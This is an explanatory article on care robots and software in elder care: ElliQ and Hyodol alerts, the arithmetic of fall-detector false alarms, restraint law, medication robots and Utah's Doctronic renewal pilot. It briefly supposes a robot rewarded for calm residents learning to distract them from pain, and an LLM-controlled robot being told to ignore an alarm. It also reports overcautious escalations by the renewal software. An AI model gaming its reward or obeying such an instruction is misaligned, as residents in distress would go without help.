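ElliQ looks like a desk lamp next to a touchscreen. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, says in its FAQ for buyers that, with the user's explicit consent, the robot updates a primary contact about changes such as feeling unwell or being in pain, and can notify that contact when the user asks for help. The company adds that ElliQ is not an emergency device, and its *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) rule out using it to reach 911.

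Intuition Robotics tells care organisations that ElliQ highlights departures from a user's normal behaviour and wellbeing. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) reports that the software tracks sleep, mood and daily activity and can alert family and clinicians to a worrying change, which the company compares to a car's "check engine light". A user who tells ElliQ that her hip hurts is reporting the problem herself, whereas here the software determines which changes are worth mentioning without anyone having reported a problem. Neither the company's account nor the article specifies how large a change must be to trigger an alert.

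*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) lists notifying a caregiver among the things ElliQ can do autonomously. Two of the seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, so the paper is a better guide to the maker's intentions than to what happens in homes. It reproduces the code of ethics in which the company promises to share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. The developers debated whether a relative who paid for the robot should have a claim on the data, and gave control to the user. The user exercises that control mainly in advance, because the FAQ describes no way to cancel a single message after giving permission.

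Hyodol is a soft doll with the character of a grandchild. About 14,500 are in use in South Korea, according to Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). Hyodol's *FAQ* lists touch, vibration and radar sensors, an app for guardians and a monitoring website for institutions. The doll can contact a person in several ways, which seem to vary by year and district.

The simplest systems leave the decision to call for help to the user, as a pendant alarm does. If the user holds the Hyodol companion doll's hand for more than three seconds, the guardian or the official in charge receives an emergency message, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. But Arab News reports that the doll also asks users to hold its hand as a sign of affection. If both functions are active on the same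 doll, a lonely person who does as it asks may set off an emergency alert.

Another alert needs no action from the user, who can prevent it only by moving. The Korea Times (2022) reports that Hyodol informs the guardian when it detects no movement for a certain period. Aju Daily reports that the period is 24 hours and that the alert goes to a control centre.

In a newer service, a person decides whether to call emergency services. Venture Square's *SK Happy Connect and Hyodol, Emergency Control System Linkage* describes a 24-hour centre that responds when the doll detects a user saying "Save me". Staff check the situation and, if it is urgent, connect the call to 119, the Korean emergency number. The trial began with 10 households and was expanding to 100.

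Hyodol also asks about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medicine. Arab News reports that users consent beforehand to sharing some of these recordings with welfare workers. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes wider sharing, with all monitoring data going to guardians and local welfare centres. Users can skip a question, but the skip is recorded.

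### Falls, pain and fear

There are at least three kinds of distress: physical emergencies, such as falls; pain or illness; and fear or agitation, which is common in dementia. Each requires something different at every step, from detecting signs of distress to physically intervening.

| | A fall | Pain or illness | Fear or agitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect** | A cry, a thud or a person lying still | A complaint, a poor night or a skipped meal | Shouting, pacing or pulling at a door |
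| **Interpret** | Has she fallen, or is she looking for a slipper? | Is this the usual backache or something new? | Is he frightened, in pain or looking for the toilet? |
| **Ask** | "Are you hurt? Can you move your legs?" | "Where does it hurt, and since when?" | One short question, which he may be unable to answer |
| **Wait or call** | Call if she doesn't answer or can't get up | Report it that day, but call at once for chest pain | Call if it continues or he is in danger |
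| **Comfort** | Stay and tell her who is coming | Keep her company without suggesting a treatment | Offer music, a familiar topic or more space |
| **Intervene** | Fetch a blanket and leave lifting until someone has checked for injuries | Bring water or the telephone | Clear obstacles and move out of his way |

ElliQ converses well, but detecting a fall is harder for it. When idle, the robot listens only for its name and uses its cameras as motion detectors. Most owners put it in the living room or kitchen, so someone who falls in the bathroom would have to be conscious and say "ElliQ" loudly enough for its microphones to pick up. One user interviewed by Fortune (2023) sometimes had to repeat herself even in ordinary conversation. After a power cut, the robot does not fully work until somebody presses a button on it, which a person on the floor may be unable to do.

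Hyodol's inactivity alert works even if the person is unconscious, but it can be very slow. With a 24-hour limit, a woman who breaks her hip after breakfast could lie there until the next morning. That limit is better suited to finding people who have died alone, of whom South Korea recorded more than 3,920 in 2024. A two-hour limit would find the woman by mid-morning, but it would also send alerts for many afternoon naps and trips to the shops. A mobile humanoid could go and look before it called anyone, which may be its clearest advantage over a doll. It might also have to open the door to whoever came. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, points out that such a robot would need to distinguish an intruder from a neighbour who heard the fall.

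Pain is harder to detect because much of the evidence is what the patient chooses to say. The woman Fortune interviewed doesn't tell ElliQ anything too personal because she doesn't quite trust a listening device. Silence is also weak evidence of distress. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) covers 12 people's conversations with Hyodol over eight months. The most talkative, a man of 57, averaged about 20 exchanges a day with a standard deviation of nearly 22, so a day without a word was well within his normal range. A man of 91 averaged less than one exchange a day. An alert based on how much people talk would either miss most of their bad days or raise false alarms on many good ones.

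To detect fear and agitation, robots can use emotion recognition, software that infers a person's feelings from words, voice, face or movement. Hyodol's version uses text. The doll asks a question, a program transcribes the answer, and a language model labels it positive, neutral or negative. Information can be lost at each stage. Lee and colleagues had to check every transcript against the audio to correct misheard words, and even an accurate transcript of "I'm fine" would omit a tremor in the voice. Pepper, the wheeled humanoid that Respess and colleagues are adapting for people with mild cognitive impairment, can also analyse tone of voice. That may help, but people may raise their voices because they are afraid, angry or not wearing their hearing aids.

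These inferences are least reliable for people with dementia, for whom they matter most. A person who can no longer describe a full bladder or a urinary infection may shout or pace instead, so a robot can correctly label the person "agitated" without identifying the cause. Intuition Robotics states that ElliQ is not designed for people with severe cognitive impairment. Kropf argues for socially assistive robots only in early dementia, because people in later stages often cannot take part in the interaction the robots require.

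### What a field test found

Most of the published evidence on Hyodol concerns low mood rather than emergencies. In *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could use the doll's records to identify users who needed treatment for depression. They trained a model on 170 users from 2024 and tested it on 45 others from 2025. Its inputs were how often people did quizzes, chatted, patted or tapped the doll and ate meals, along with their education and the share of positive answers to the daily questions. It did not use the content of their conversations.

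A psychiatrist had diagnosed 10 people in the test group with depression that needed referral, and the model flagged nine of them, a sensitivity of 90%. With so few cases, one more miss would have reduced that to 80%. The model also flagged 28 of the 35 people without such depression, so only nine of its 37 flags (24%) were correct.

A welfare centre that referred all 45 users would have been right about 10 of them, or 22%, so the model did little better than that. A smaller share of its flags would be correct where depression is less common. In the 2024 group, only 14 of the 170 users had a diagnosis needing referral, and at the same error rates about 9% of flags in such a group would be correct. A second test, for any depressive symptoms, implies 40 flags from what the paper describes as the same fixed model, and the paper does not explain why this number differs from the first test.

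Jung and colleagues acknowledge the false positives and recommend following a flag with a short phone call from the welfare centre, or a check with a caregiver, before anyone makes a referral. This is sensible, but the calls take up some of the staff time the robot was supposed to save.

None of this measures how well a robot detects falls. The Hyodol studies did not count how many emergency alerts were real, and the New Hampshire team's bed alarm provides too few events to calculate an error rate.

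### The arithmetic of false alarms

A good fall detector may still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 care home residents have a total of 150 falls a year, and that the robots detect 95% of the falls and raise one false alarm per resident every 100 days. The robots would then raise about 143 real alarms and 365 false ones a year.

Real alerts: 150 × 0.95 ≈ 143 a year

False alerts: 100 × (365 / 100) = 365 a year

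Share that are real: 143 / (143 + 365) ≈ 28%

About seven in ten alerts will be false alarms, even though the detector is not especially inaccurate. A resident falls only about once every eight months, so the detector has far more chances to mistake an ordinary moment for a fall than to detect a real one.

About 500 alerts a year is fewer than two a day, which a home of that size could probably manage. But the same staff also answer call bells, bed alarms, pain reports and inactivity alerts. Five systems with this false alarm rate would produce five false alarms a day, many of them at night, when few staff are on duty. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly, silence the device or assume the next alarm is false too, which is known as alarm fatigue. If the staff responded promptly to only four fall alerts in five, about 29 detected falls a year would wait for help, in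 addition to the seven or eight the robots missed.

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, so that a robot calls only when the evidence is stronger. Another is to have the robot ask the resident first and call unless they wave it away. With further invented figures, the trade-off looks like this:

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Falls not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original detector** | 143 | 365 | 28% | 7–8 |
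| **Higher threshold:** detects 80% of falls, one false alarm per resident every 400 days | 120 | 91 | 57% | 30 |
| **Asks first:** residents dismiss 80% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | 128 | 73 | 64% | 22 |

The higher threshold doubles the share of alerts that are real, but it also quadruples the number of falls that trigger no alert. The harm shifts from tired staff to residents left lying on the floor. Staff notice every false alarm, but a missed fall may not be discovered until breakfast, so a manager who responds to complaints will tend to set the threshold too high.

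Asking residents before calling for help looks better in the table only because so few of them dismiss a real fall. If a third did, perhaps because many had dementia, 55 falls a year would go unreported.

A low share of real alerts can still be the right choice. Suppose a missed fall does M units of harm and a false alarm F units. A robot that estimates the probability of a fall as p should call when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

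p > F / (F + M)

If a missed fall is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should call for help whenever the probability of a fall is above about 5%, and most of its calls may well be false. The threshold should be lower for a resident on blood thinners, who could bleed dangerously after a blow to the head. But the harm from a false alarm grows with repetition, because each one makes staff a little less likely to hurry to the next. Setting the threshold therefore requires a judgement about staffing as well as falls, and it seems unwise to leave that entirely to the manufacturer.

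### When the resident says not to call

Suppose a woman falls, the robot asks whether she is hurt, and she replies, "I'm fine, don't ring my daughter." In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has the capacity to make her own decisions, and an unwise decision does not in itself prove otherwise. She may just want ten minutes to get her breath back. But if she hit her head, the injury that makes help urgent could also confuse her into refusing it. A nurse would look at her pupils, ask her what day it is and watch her try to move, while a robot may have only her words and a camera image to go on.

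Intuition Robotics' code of ethics calls for the user's wishes to guide every decision and for the robot always to act in the user's best interest. These principles usually agree, but they may conflict when a user in distress doesn't want the robot to call for help. Berlinger and colleagues treat the user's control over personal data as part of what separates a companion from a surveillance device. There are practical as well as moral reasons to agree with them, since a user whose robot reports her against her wishes may unplug it or stop telling it when she is ill. But some older people hide falls because they fear losing their homes, and a robot that always obeyed them would help them hide injuries as serious as a broken hip.

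The best time to decide how the robot should respond to a fall is before one happens. While well, the user could tell the robot to respect "don't call" for ten minutes, then ask again, and ring a neighbour if she is still on the floor or no longer answers. She could rule out calls to her daughter at work but not calls to an ambulance. Before making a call, the robot should tell her whom it is about to ring. She would then have made most of the decisions herself, much as the New Hampshire households did when they set rules for reminders.

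A rule set in advance won't cover every case, because it may be out of date or the robot may misjudge whether the user has got up. Other people might also ask a robot to keep quiet, and someone could tell a robot controlled by a language model to ignore an alarm altogether. Alerts about refused medicine raise a similar conflict.

### Comfort in place of help

A robot that is good at calming people can also delay the medical help they need. In *Huggable integrated socially assistive robots*, a 2025 study of long-term care, caregivers valued the Hyodol robot for calming people and reducing anxiety during care. They expected its soft body to suit residents with advanced dementia, who rely more on touch than on speech. A song and a soft hand to hold may be all a resident needs when an unfamiliar room frightens him, but if he is shouting because he has a fractured wrist, they may quieten him and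 delay the X-ray.

The 2025 study by Jung and colleagues suggests that people can like a robot's company without getting better. Among 278 users of the Hyodol doll, average scores for depression and loneliness improved over about six months, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. There was no comparison group, and the users also received home care visits, so the doll may not account for all of the improvement. Among the 14 users with clinically diagnosed depressive symptoms, neither depression scale changed significantly, although scores improved slightly on one and worsened slightly on the other. These users still gave the doll 2.85 out of 4 for satisfaction, but 14 people are too few to prove that it doesn't help such patients.

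People in severe distress need human help, and it is not always clear how a robot would connect them to it. Oitzman and Demaitre report that ElliQ monitors conversations for mental health crises and responds with scripted, legally approved resources. A script is safer than improvised advice, but giving someone a helpline number does not alert anyone else that they need help. In their 2026 study of Hyodol, Jung and colleagues leave timely alerts about suicide risk to future work.

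Comforting a resident and calling for help would be better treated as separate decisions. A robot could play music while it contacted the night nurse, and a resident sounding calmer should not be enough to close an alert whose cause nobody has found. Developers should also be careful about measuring success by calmness. A robot rewarded for keeping residents quiet might find an unwanted shortcut, as happened with AIREC's early rewards, and learn to distract people from their pain. No study has reported this in a care robot, but developers could easily create the incentive by accident.

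The devices may also reassure families too easily. Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse who recommends Hyodol, told the reporters that she had seen it ease depression, but she worried that relatives might visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents. Visitors are often the ones who notice swollen ankles or a strange smell in the kitchen. Emmer De Albuquerque Green argues in *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?* for continued investment in training care workers and family caregivers, because they will be the ones to witness any harm the technology does.

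### Blocking and holding

In the New Hampshire home with the bed alarm, the robot only spoke to the patient. A care humanoid could stand in a doorway or hold the patient's wrist. These actions may amount to restraint, which is the use of physical or chemical means to limit a person's movement against their will or without their consent.

Under the Mental Capacity Act, a carer restrains someone by using or threatening force to make them do something they resist, or by restricting their freedom of movement, whether or not they resist. A robot parked across a bedroom door could therefore restrain a resident who never tries to push past it.

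The Act protects a carer from liability for restraint only if the carer reasonably believes that the person lacks capacity in the matter, that restraint is in the person's best interests, and that it is necessary to prevent harm to them. The restraint must also be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restraint that deprives someone of their liberty needs separate legal authorisation.

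Parliament wrote these conditions for people, and it is hard to see how a robot could hold a reasonable belief in the legal sense. The belief would presumably have to belong to the carer who configured the robot, perhaps weeks earlier and without knowing why the resident would head for the door. The resident might be confused and about to walk into the snow, or he might have smelled smoke. A general instruction to keep him in his room could not be proportionate in both cases.

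In American nursing homes that take part in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, residents have a federal right to be free from restraints that staff impose for discipline or convenience and that no medical symptom requires. Where a restraint is justified, the home must use the least restrictive option for the shortest time and keep reviewing the need for it. Federal guidance for inspectors defines a physical restraint as a manual method or device, attached or next to the body, that limits movement and that the resident cannot easily remove. A humanoid with its arm around a resident's waist would seem to fit this definition, and so might one standing so close to a chair that the resident couldn't get up.

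In this guidance, convenience includes controlling a resident's behaviour with less effort from staff when this is not in the resident's interest. A home that used robots to keep people seated because it was short of night staff would have trouble defending the practice. A movement alarm can also count as a restraint if the resident becomes afraid to move in case it goes off. A spoken warning from a robot beside the bed could have the same effect if a patient learned to lie still to avoid it.

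The clinical objections to holding people are at least as strong. An agitated person who feels trapped often fights harder, and frail skin tears easily. Carers usually try to find out what the person wants, give them room, walk with them or change the subject. A humanoid could do some of this while calling for help.

If a resident were about to step off the top of a staircase, a carer would grab him, and the law would very probably support a brief hold. A robot that let him pass and paged the night nurse would avoid restraining him, but he could fall before the nurse arrived.

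## Giving medication: reminders, dispensing and changes of dose

Nurses take several steps to give someone a tablet. They notice that a dose is due, fetch it, check that they have the right patient and drug, hand it over and watch the patient swallow it. Sometimes they withhold it. Changing the dose or renewing the prescription is usually a prescriber's job. Mistakes tend to matter more, and last longer, towards the end of this sequence. A reminder at the wrong time may spoil a morning, while a mistaken 90-day renewal can leave a patient on the wrong treatment for three months.

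### What a nurse checks at each step

Nursing students learn the "rights" of medication administration: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Longer lists add the right reason, the right documentation and the right response, which means checking later whether the drug worked. Many also include the patient's right to refuse.

For the first five checks, the nurse mostly compares the wristband, the label and the clock with the medicine chart, and machines are good at this. Checking the reason and the response is harder, because it requires knowing why the patient takes the drug and how the patient is today.

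| Step | What a nurse checks | What a robot would have to perceive or judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Remind** | The dose is due and the patient hasn't already had it | Where the patient is, and whether someone gave the dose without recording it |
| **Fetch** | The medicine is in date and properly stored | Which of several similar containers to pick up |
| **Identify** | Name and date of birth, then the label against the chart | A wristband or a face, and small print on a curved bottle |
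| **Hand over** | The number of tablets, and whether the patient is upright and awake enough to swallow | Drowsiness, a cough, a tablet dropped in the bedclothes |
| **Confirm** | The patient has swallowed and the mouth is empty | The difference between swallowing a tablet and tucking it into a cheek |
| **Withhold** | Pulse, blood pressure, new symptoms and recent test results | Whether this dose would do more harm than missing it |
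| **Change the dose** | What the prescriber wants, unless a written instruction allows a range | Whether the drug is working and what more or less of it would do |
| **Renew** | The prescriber reviews side effects, interactions and continuing need | Whether the treatment still suits a patient whose health may have changed |

Even a reminder can do harm. Suppose a woman with dementia takes her tablets at eight and forgets. If a robot with no record of the dose reminds her at ten past, she may take them again. Repeating an ignored reminder is safe only if the robot can reliably establish that she didn't act on the first one, and the New Hampshire team's pill-bottle sensor showed how difficult that is.

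### Wrong patient, wrong drug

Wrong-patient errors often begin with a reasonable assumption. For example, a carer may take Mr Lewis's tablets to the chair where he always sits and give them to someone else who is sitting there. Asking "Are you Mr Lewis?" doesn't help much, because a confused or deaf person may say yes to any name. Nurses therefore ask patients to give their own name and date of birth. Care home residents often wear no wristband, so staff rely on a photograph beside the chart and on knowing the residents, but a temporary carer on a first night shift doesn't know them.

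A robot could identify residents by checking a tag. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2024), in *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration*, list a hospital robot that identifies patients with infrared and NFC, the short-range radio used in contactless bank cards. However, a robot that relies on a tag will misidentify a resident who is wearing someone else's, for example on a cardigan that the laundry returned to the wrong room.

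Drugs are also easy to confuse. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety and makes people sleepy. A camera that reads every letter may do better here than a tired person, provided the label faces the camera. Accuracy also depends on how the medicines are stored. Wang and colleagues report that a robot prepares chemotherapy more accurately than people do by hand, but they list retrieval errors as a limitation of a robot that collects medicines from a stockpile, and add that the stockpile has to be well organised. A hospital pharmacy can give every vial a barcode and a fixed place, but few people store medicines that way at home.

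The number of doses makes small error rates matter. Take an invented care home with 100 residents and four medicine rounds a day:

100 × 4 × 365 = 146,000 hand-overs a year

A robot that gave 400 doses a day and matched patient and medicine correctly 99.9% of the time would still make 146 mistakes a year. Adding a second check with the same error rate would cut this to about one mistake in seven years, but only if the two checks failed independently. If a carer had put Mr Lewis's tablets in another resident's tray, a robot that checked the tray's label against the resident's face would find a match and give that resident the wrong tablets.

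### How the Assist-As-Needed robot chooses its help

Occupational therapists, who help people keep doing everyday tasks for themselves, try to give the least help that works. One of their assessment manuals sets out nine levels of help, from spoken support to complete assistance. Wilson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task*, explain that each level shifts more responsibility from the patient to the therapist, so therapists move to a higher level only when the patient is stuck or unsafe.

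*Assist-As-Needed* describes an attempt by a team at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts to make a Pepper robot give people only as much help with their medication as they need. The design has three levels of help. At the first, the robot gives a spoken reminder to a person who has merely forgotten. The second adds gestures. The third is for a person who cannot find the medicine or follow the steps, and the robot leads them to the bottle and then gives instructions one at a time.

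For full guidance, the researchers first give the robot a map and mark the places where the bottle might be. The robot drives to the first place, turns its head from side to side and runs the pictures through an object detector that the team trained on 1,200 images. If it detects no pill bottle, it goes to the next place. If it finds one, a depth camera gives the bottle's position, and the robot turns and points. The angles follow from the vector d between the arm and the bottle:

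sideways angle = atan2(d_y, d_x)

vertical angle = atan2(d_z, √(d_x² + d_y²))

For a bottle one metre ahead, half a metre to the left and 30 cm below the shoulder, the arm swings about 27° to the left and 15° down.

The robot talks the person through opening the bottle, taking the prescribed number of pills and drinking some water. The person presses a button on the robot's tablet and speaks. One program transcribes the words, and a language model, GPT-4o, interprets them and composes the reply. After each instruction, the robot waits for confirmation, and if none comes in time, it repeats or rephrases the instruction. At the end, it asks whether the person has taken the medicine.

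Within a level, the robot responds to events such as an empty shelf or an unanswered question. It is much less clear when the robot should move up a level, because the paper doesn't specify how long a pause or how many failed prompts would make it stop talking and start leading the way. The team hopes to use gaze as a cue, since someone who stares at a bottle without reaching for it may be confused, but the current robot does not react to gaze.

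The robot also leaves the patient to check most of the five rights. Its detector distinguishes a pill bottle from a water bottle, but nothing in the described system reads the label, so it would presumably accept a husband's tablets from the same shelf. The phrase "the prescribed number" doesn't help someone who has forgotten the number. The robot also relies on the patient's word that they swallowed anything.

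### What the test with 12 adults measured

The researchers tested the robot in a university laboratory with 12 healthy adults, nine of them in their twenties. Half were familiar with dementia or had cared for someone with it, but none had it themselves. The researchers say they wanted to find problems before involving vulnerable people, which is a good reason to start with healthy adults.

Each participant looked for an empty pill bottle in a cluttered room and opened it. They first searched on their own, and the robot gave spoken hints only if they asked. After a 15-minute break, with the bottle moved and the room rearranged, they searched again with full guidance.

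| | Spoken hints on request | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Average time to find the bottle** | 91.8 seconds | 29.7 seconds |
| **Average exchanges with the robot** | 3 | 5.5 |
| **Average workload score (0–100, lower is easier)** | 20.24 | 13.89 |

Participants found the bottle in a third of the time with the robot's guidance. This large difference is not very surprising, because the robot had a map of where bottles might be and the participants didn't. The guided search also came second, when people had already practised once. Average workload ratings were roughly 2.8 and 2.3 out of ten, so low that the task was probably too easy to reveal much. Participants rated the robot's usability at 83 out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 70 to 96.

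The test didn't examine the adaptive part of the design. The researchers fixed the level of help in advance for each search, and in the guided search the participant pressed a button to start the robot moving. The test is therefore evidence that full guidance works for healthy people in one room, but it provides little evidence about whether the robot can recognise who needs guidance.

The study also provides little evidence about daily use by patients with dementia. Participants completed the task by opening an empty bottle, so they did not have to choose a number of tablets, swallow them or remember an hour later that they had done so. The recording buttons confused some healthy adults, and others complained of slow responses. A person with dementia who gets no answer for several seconds may wander off or open the bottle again. The team plans to replace the buttons with a spoken command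 or a sensor that reacts when someone comes close, and to test the robot with older people and people with mild cognitive impairment. Establishing whether the robot improves treatment would require a trial lasting months in real homes, with a count of missed and doubled doses. The trial should also examine whether people lose skills because the robot always leads them to the bottle, a loss that the principle of least help is meant to prevent.

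### Locked dispensers and the person who fills them

An automated home dispenser is a simpler machine, but it controls access to medication much more tightly. Wilson and colleagues describe devices that unlock one compartment at the set time and keep the rest shut, so the patient can reach only the dose that is due. For someone who forgets having taken a dose, this may be safer than a talking robot that points to a full bottle.

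Someone still has to sort the tablets into the dispenser's compartments, and often program the device too. That person makes the important choices, usually days before the patient takes the tablets, and the dispenser carries them out to the minute, including any mistakes. If a daughter filling it on Sunday evening puts two water tablets in each morning compartment instead of one, it may release a double dose every morning until the next Sunday. It could not detect that her mother had stopped drinking fluids and was becoming dehydrated.

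Wilson and colleagues designed their own robot to help people sort pills. It watched a person place pills in a grid of seven days by four times of day, counted the pills in each square and offered increasing levels of help. The researchers wanted the patient to keep control of the task, so they ruled out remote operators and did not allow the robot to touch the pills or the person. The robot recognised pills by colour, which suited a laboratory but would not distinguish between the many common medicines that are white tablets.

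Four experienced occupational therapists reviewed the team's analysis of the task and found it comprehensive, but thought it paid too little attention to safety. The team then tested two prototypes, a physical robot and an on-screen version, with 31 university students. The main finding was that students who greeted the physical robot enjoyed the session less than those who didn't, while those who greeted the on-screen version enjoyed it more. This finding doesn't show how many pills end up in the wrong square.

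A humanoid could combine the two approaches by leading a patient to a locked dispenser, encouraging them and noticing if they left the tablets in the tray. The lock would prevent most double doses, and a person would still set the schedule.

### A dose that is on time and should wait

Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 84 and takes a 5 mg tablet of ramipril for high blood pressure at eight every morning. One morning she stands up, grips the bed rail and says she feels dizzy. A robot arrives on time, recognises her face, reads the label, counts one tablet and offers it with water. It has the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.

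A nurse would hold the tablet back and find out more. Mrs Hall's blood pressure is 124/72 lying down, which looks healthy, but 96/60 after a minute on her feet. The first number has fallen by 28, and clinicians generally treat a fall of 20 or more within three minutes of standing as postural hypotension, a drop in pressure that can make people faint. When the nurse asks, Mrs Hall says she has had diarrhoea since Monday. She is probably short of fluid, and ramipril could lower her pressure further and strain her kidneys. The nurse helps her to sit, calls the prescriber and records the reason for withholding the dose.

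A fixed rule might have caught this, but only if the robot measured Mrs Hall's blood pressure while she was standing. Prescribers sometimes write an instruction to withhold a tablet if the first number is below 100, and a robot with a blood-pressure cuff could follow it. But if the robot took the reading while she was still in bed, it would record 124 and give her the tablet. To get a standing reading, it would have to ask her to stand up while dizzy and be ready to catch her.

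A more cautious rule, to withhold the tablet whenever the patient feels dizzy, would harm other patients. Someone who is dizzy most mornings because of an inner-ear problem could have dangerously high blood pressure after a few weeks without tablets. With some other drugs, one missed dose is enough to cause trouble. A person with Parkinson's disease whose tablet comes late may be unable to get out of a chair. So withholding medication cannot be the robot's safe default, just as halting cannot be its safe default while it is holding a patient.

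Mrs Hall's tablet can probably wait an hour, so the robot can leave it locked away, keep her seated and page a nurse rather than decide alone. The robot would need to treat "the room has gone swimmy" as a reason to interrupt the schedule, and the home would need a nurse who can come. If every vague complaint triggered a call, staff would soon be flooded with false alarms, as can happen with fall detectors.

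### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

A prescriber renewing Mrs Hall's tablets faces the same question over a longer period. In Utah, part of that judgement is passing to a chatbot from the company Doctronic, which asks patients about their health. The chatbot has no body and does not dispense tablets, but it has processed renewals for people in the state since the start of 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

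The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, the legal category for drugs with a high risk of abuse. The company also excluded injections and began with 191 common medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list is wider than the word "routine" suggests, and includes hydralazine, hydroxyzine, blood thinners, the dementia drugs donepezil and memantine, and several blood-pressure drugs such as ramipril.

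Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. If it finds one, a doctor takes over. Otherwise it works through eight points:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. side effects
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements
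6. recent illness and any blood tests that are due
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

This goes well beyond the five rights, and a hurried doctor may well ask less. But it relies on the patient's answers, and none of the eight points requires a fresh blood-pressure reading, let alone one taken standing. Someone on donepezil may not remember a fainting spell that a daughter would have mentioned. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved record requirements among its changes.

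Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends the renewal and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare reports instead that the company would check only a tenth of cases in the middle phase. The difference matters because this is the first phase in which a patient could collect a mistaken renewal before a doctor had seen it. Patients can ask for a doctor at any stage, and pharmacists can send a renewal back.

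The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the pilot to stop. Their clinical argument, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, was that every refill needs a fresh assessment because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. This answers the board's concern about the first phase but not its concern about later ones. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, but Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expected to move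 to fully automated refills soon.

### How often the doctors agreed

The state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| | Requests | The reviewing doctor agreed | The reviewing doctor did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
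| **Software passed the case to a doctor** | 280 | 193 | 87 thought it overly cautious |

A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information and usually thought the renewal was fine. Counting approval by either doctor raises agreement from 91% to 97%, leaving about 22 renewals in every 1,000 requests that neither doctor would have approved on the information given. The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because only the doubtful cases got a second opinion. No second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, though one could have objected to some of them.

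The lower figure is fairer, and may be about as high as agreement can get, since, according to the state's slides, the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case from what the software had collected. If Mrs Hall's dizziness never came up, the doctor would see no problem in the record and approve the renewal, which would count as agreement with the software. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which would be more informative if some patients also saw a doctor who assessed them without the software's record.

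Agreement also doesn't show that patients benefit. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients were better off. They might be, because people who run out of blood-pressure tablets and can't get an appointment are at risk too, and most Utah counties are short of primary care doctors. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, points out in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that patients who skip the visit lose a chance of preventive care.

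Overcaution is the easier fault to measure, because a doctor can see at once that an escalation wasn't needed. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The state indicated in TechTarget that it was in no hurry. It is right to be patient, because the change could eliminate some of the 193 useful escalations along with the 87 needless ones.

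Utah has gone further with drugs that carry less risk. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that in October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using software to write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, and that a doctor approves them in advance for only the first 100 patients. The state also dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list and approved a second refill service, August AI. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that August AI is not allowed to change doses either. If Mrs Hall told either refill service that she felt faint on standing, it could pass her to a doctor but could not halve her dose.

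## When the patient refuses: the Andersons' robot and the forced-medication experiments

A week later, Mrs Hall has recovered from her stomach upset and her blood pressure is steady, so her dose of ramipril suits her again. When the robot brings it at eight, she pushes the cup away and says, "I'm not having that."

### How nurses handle a refusal

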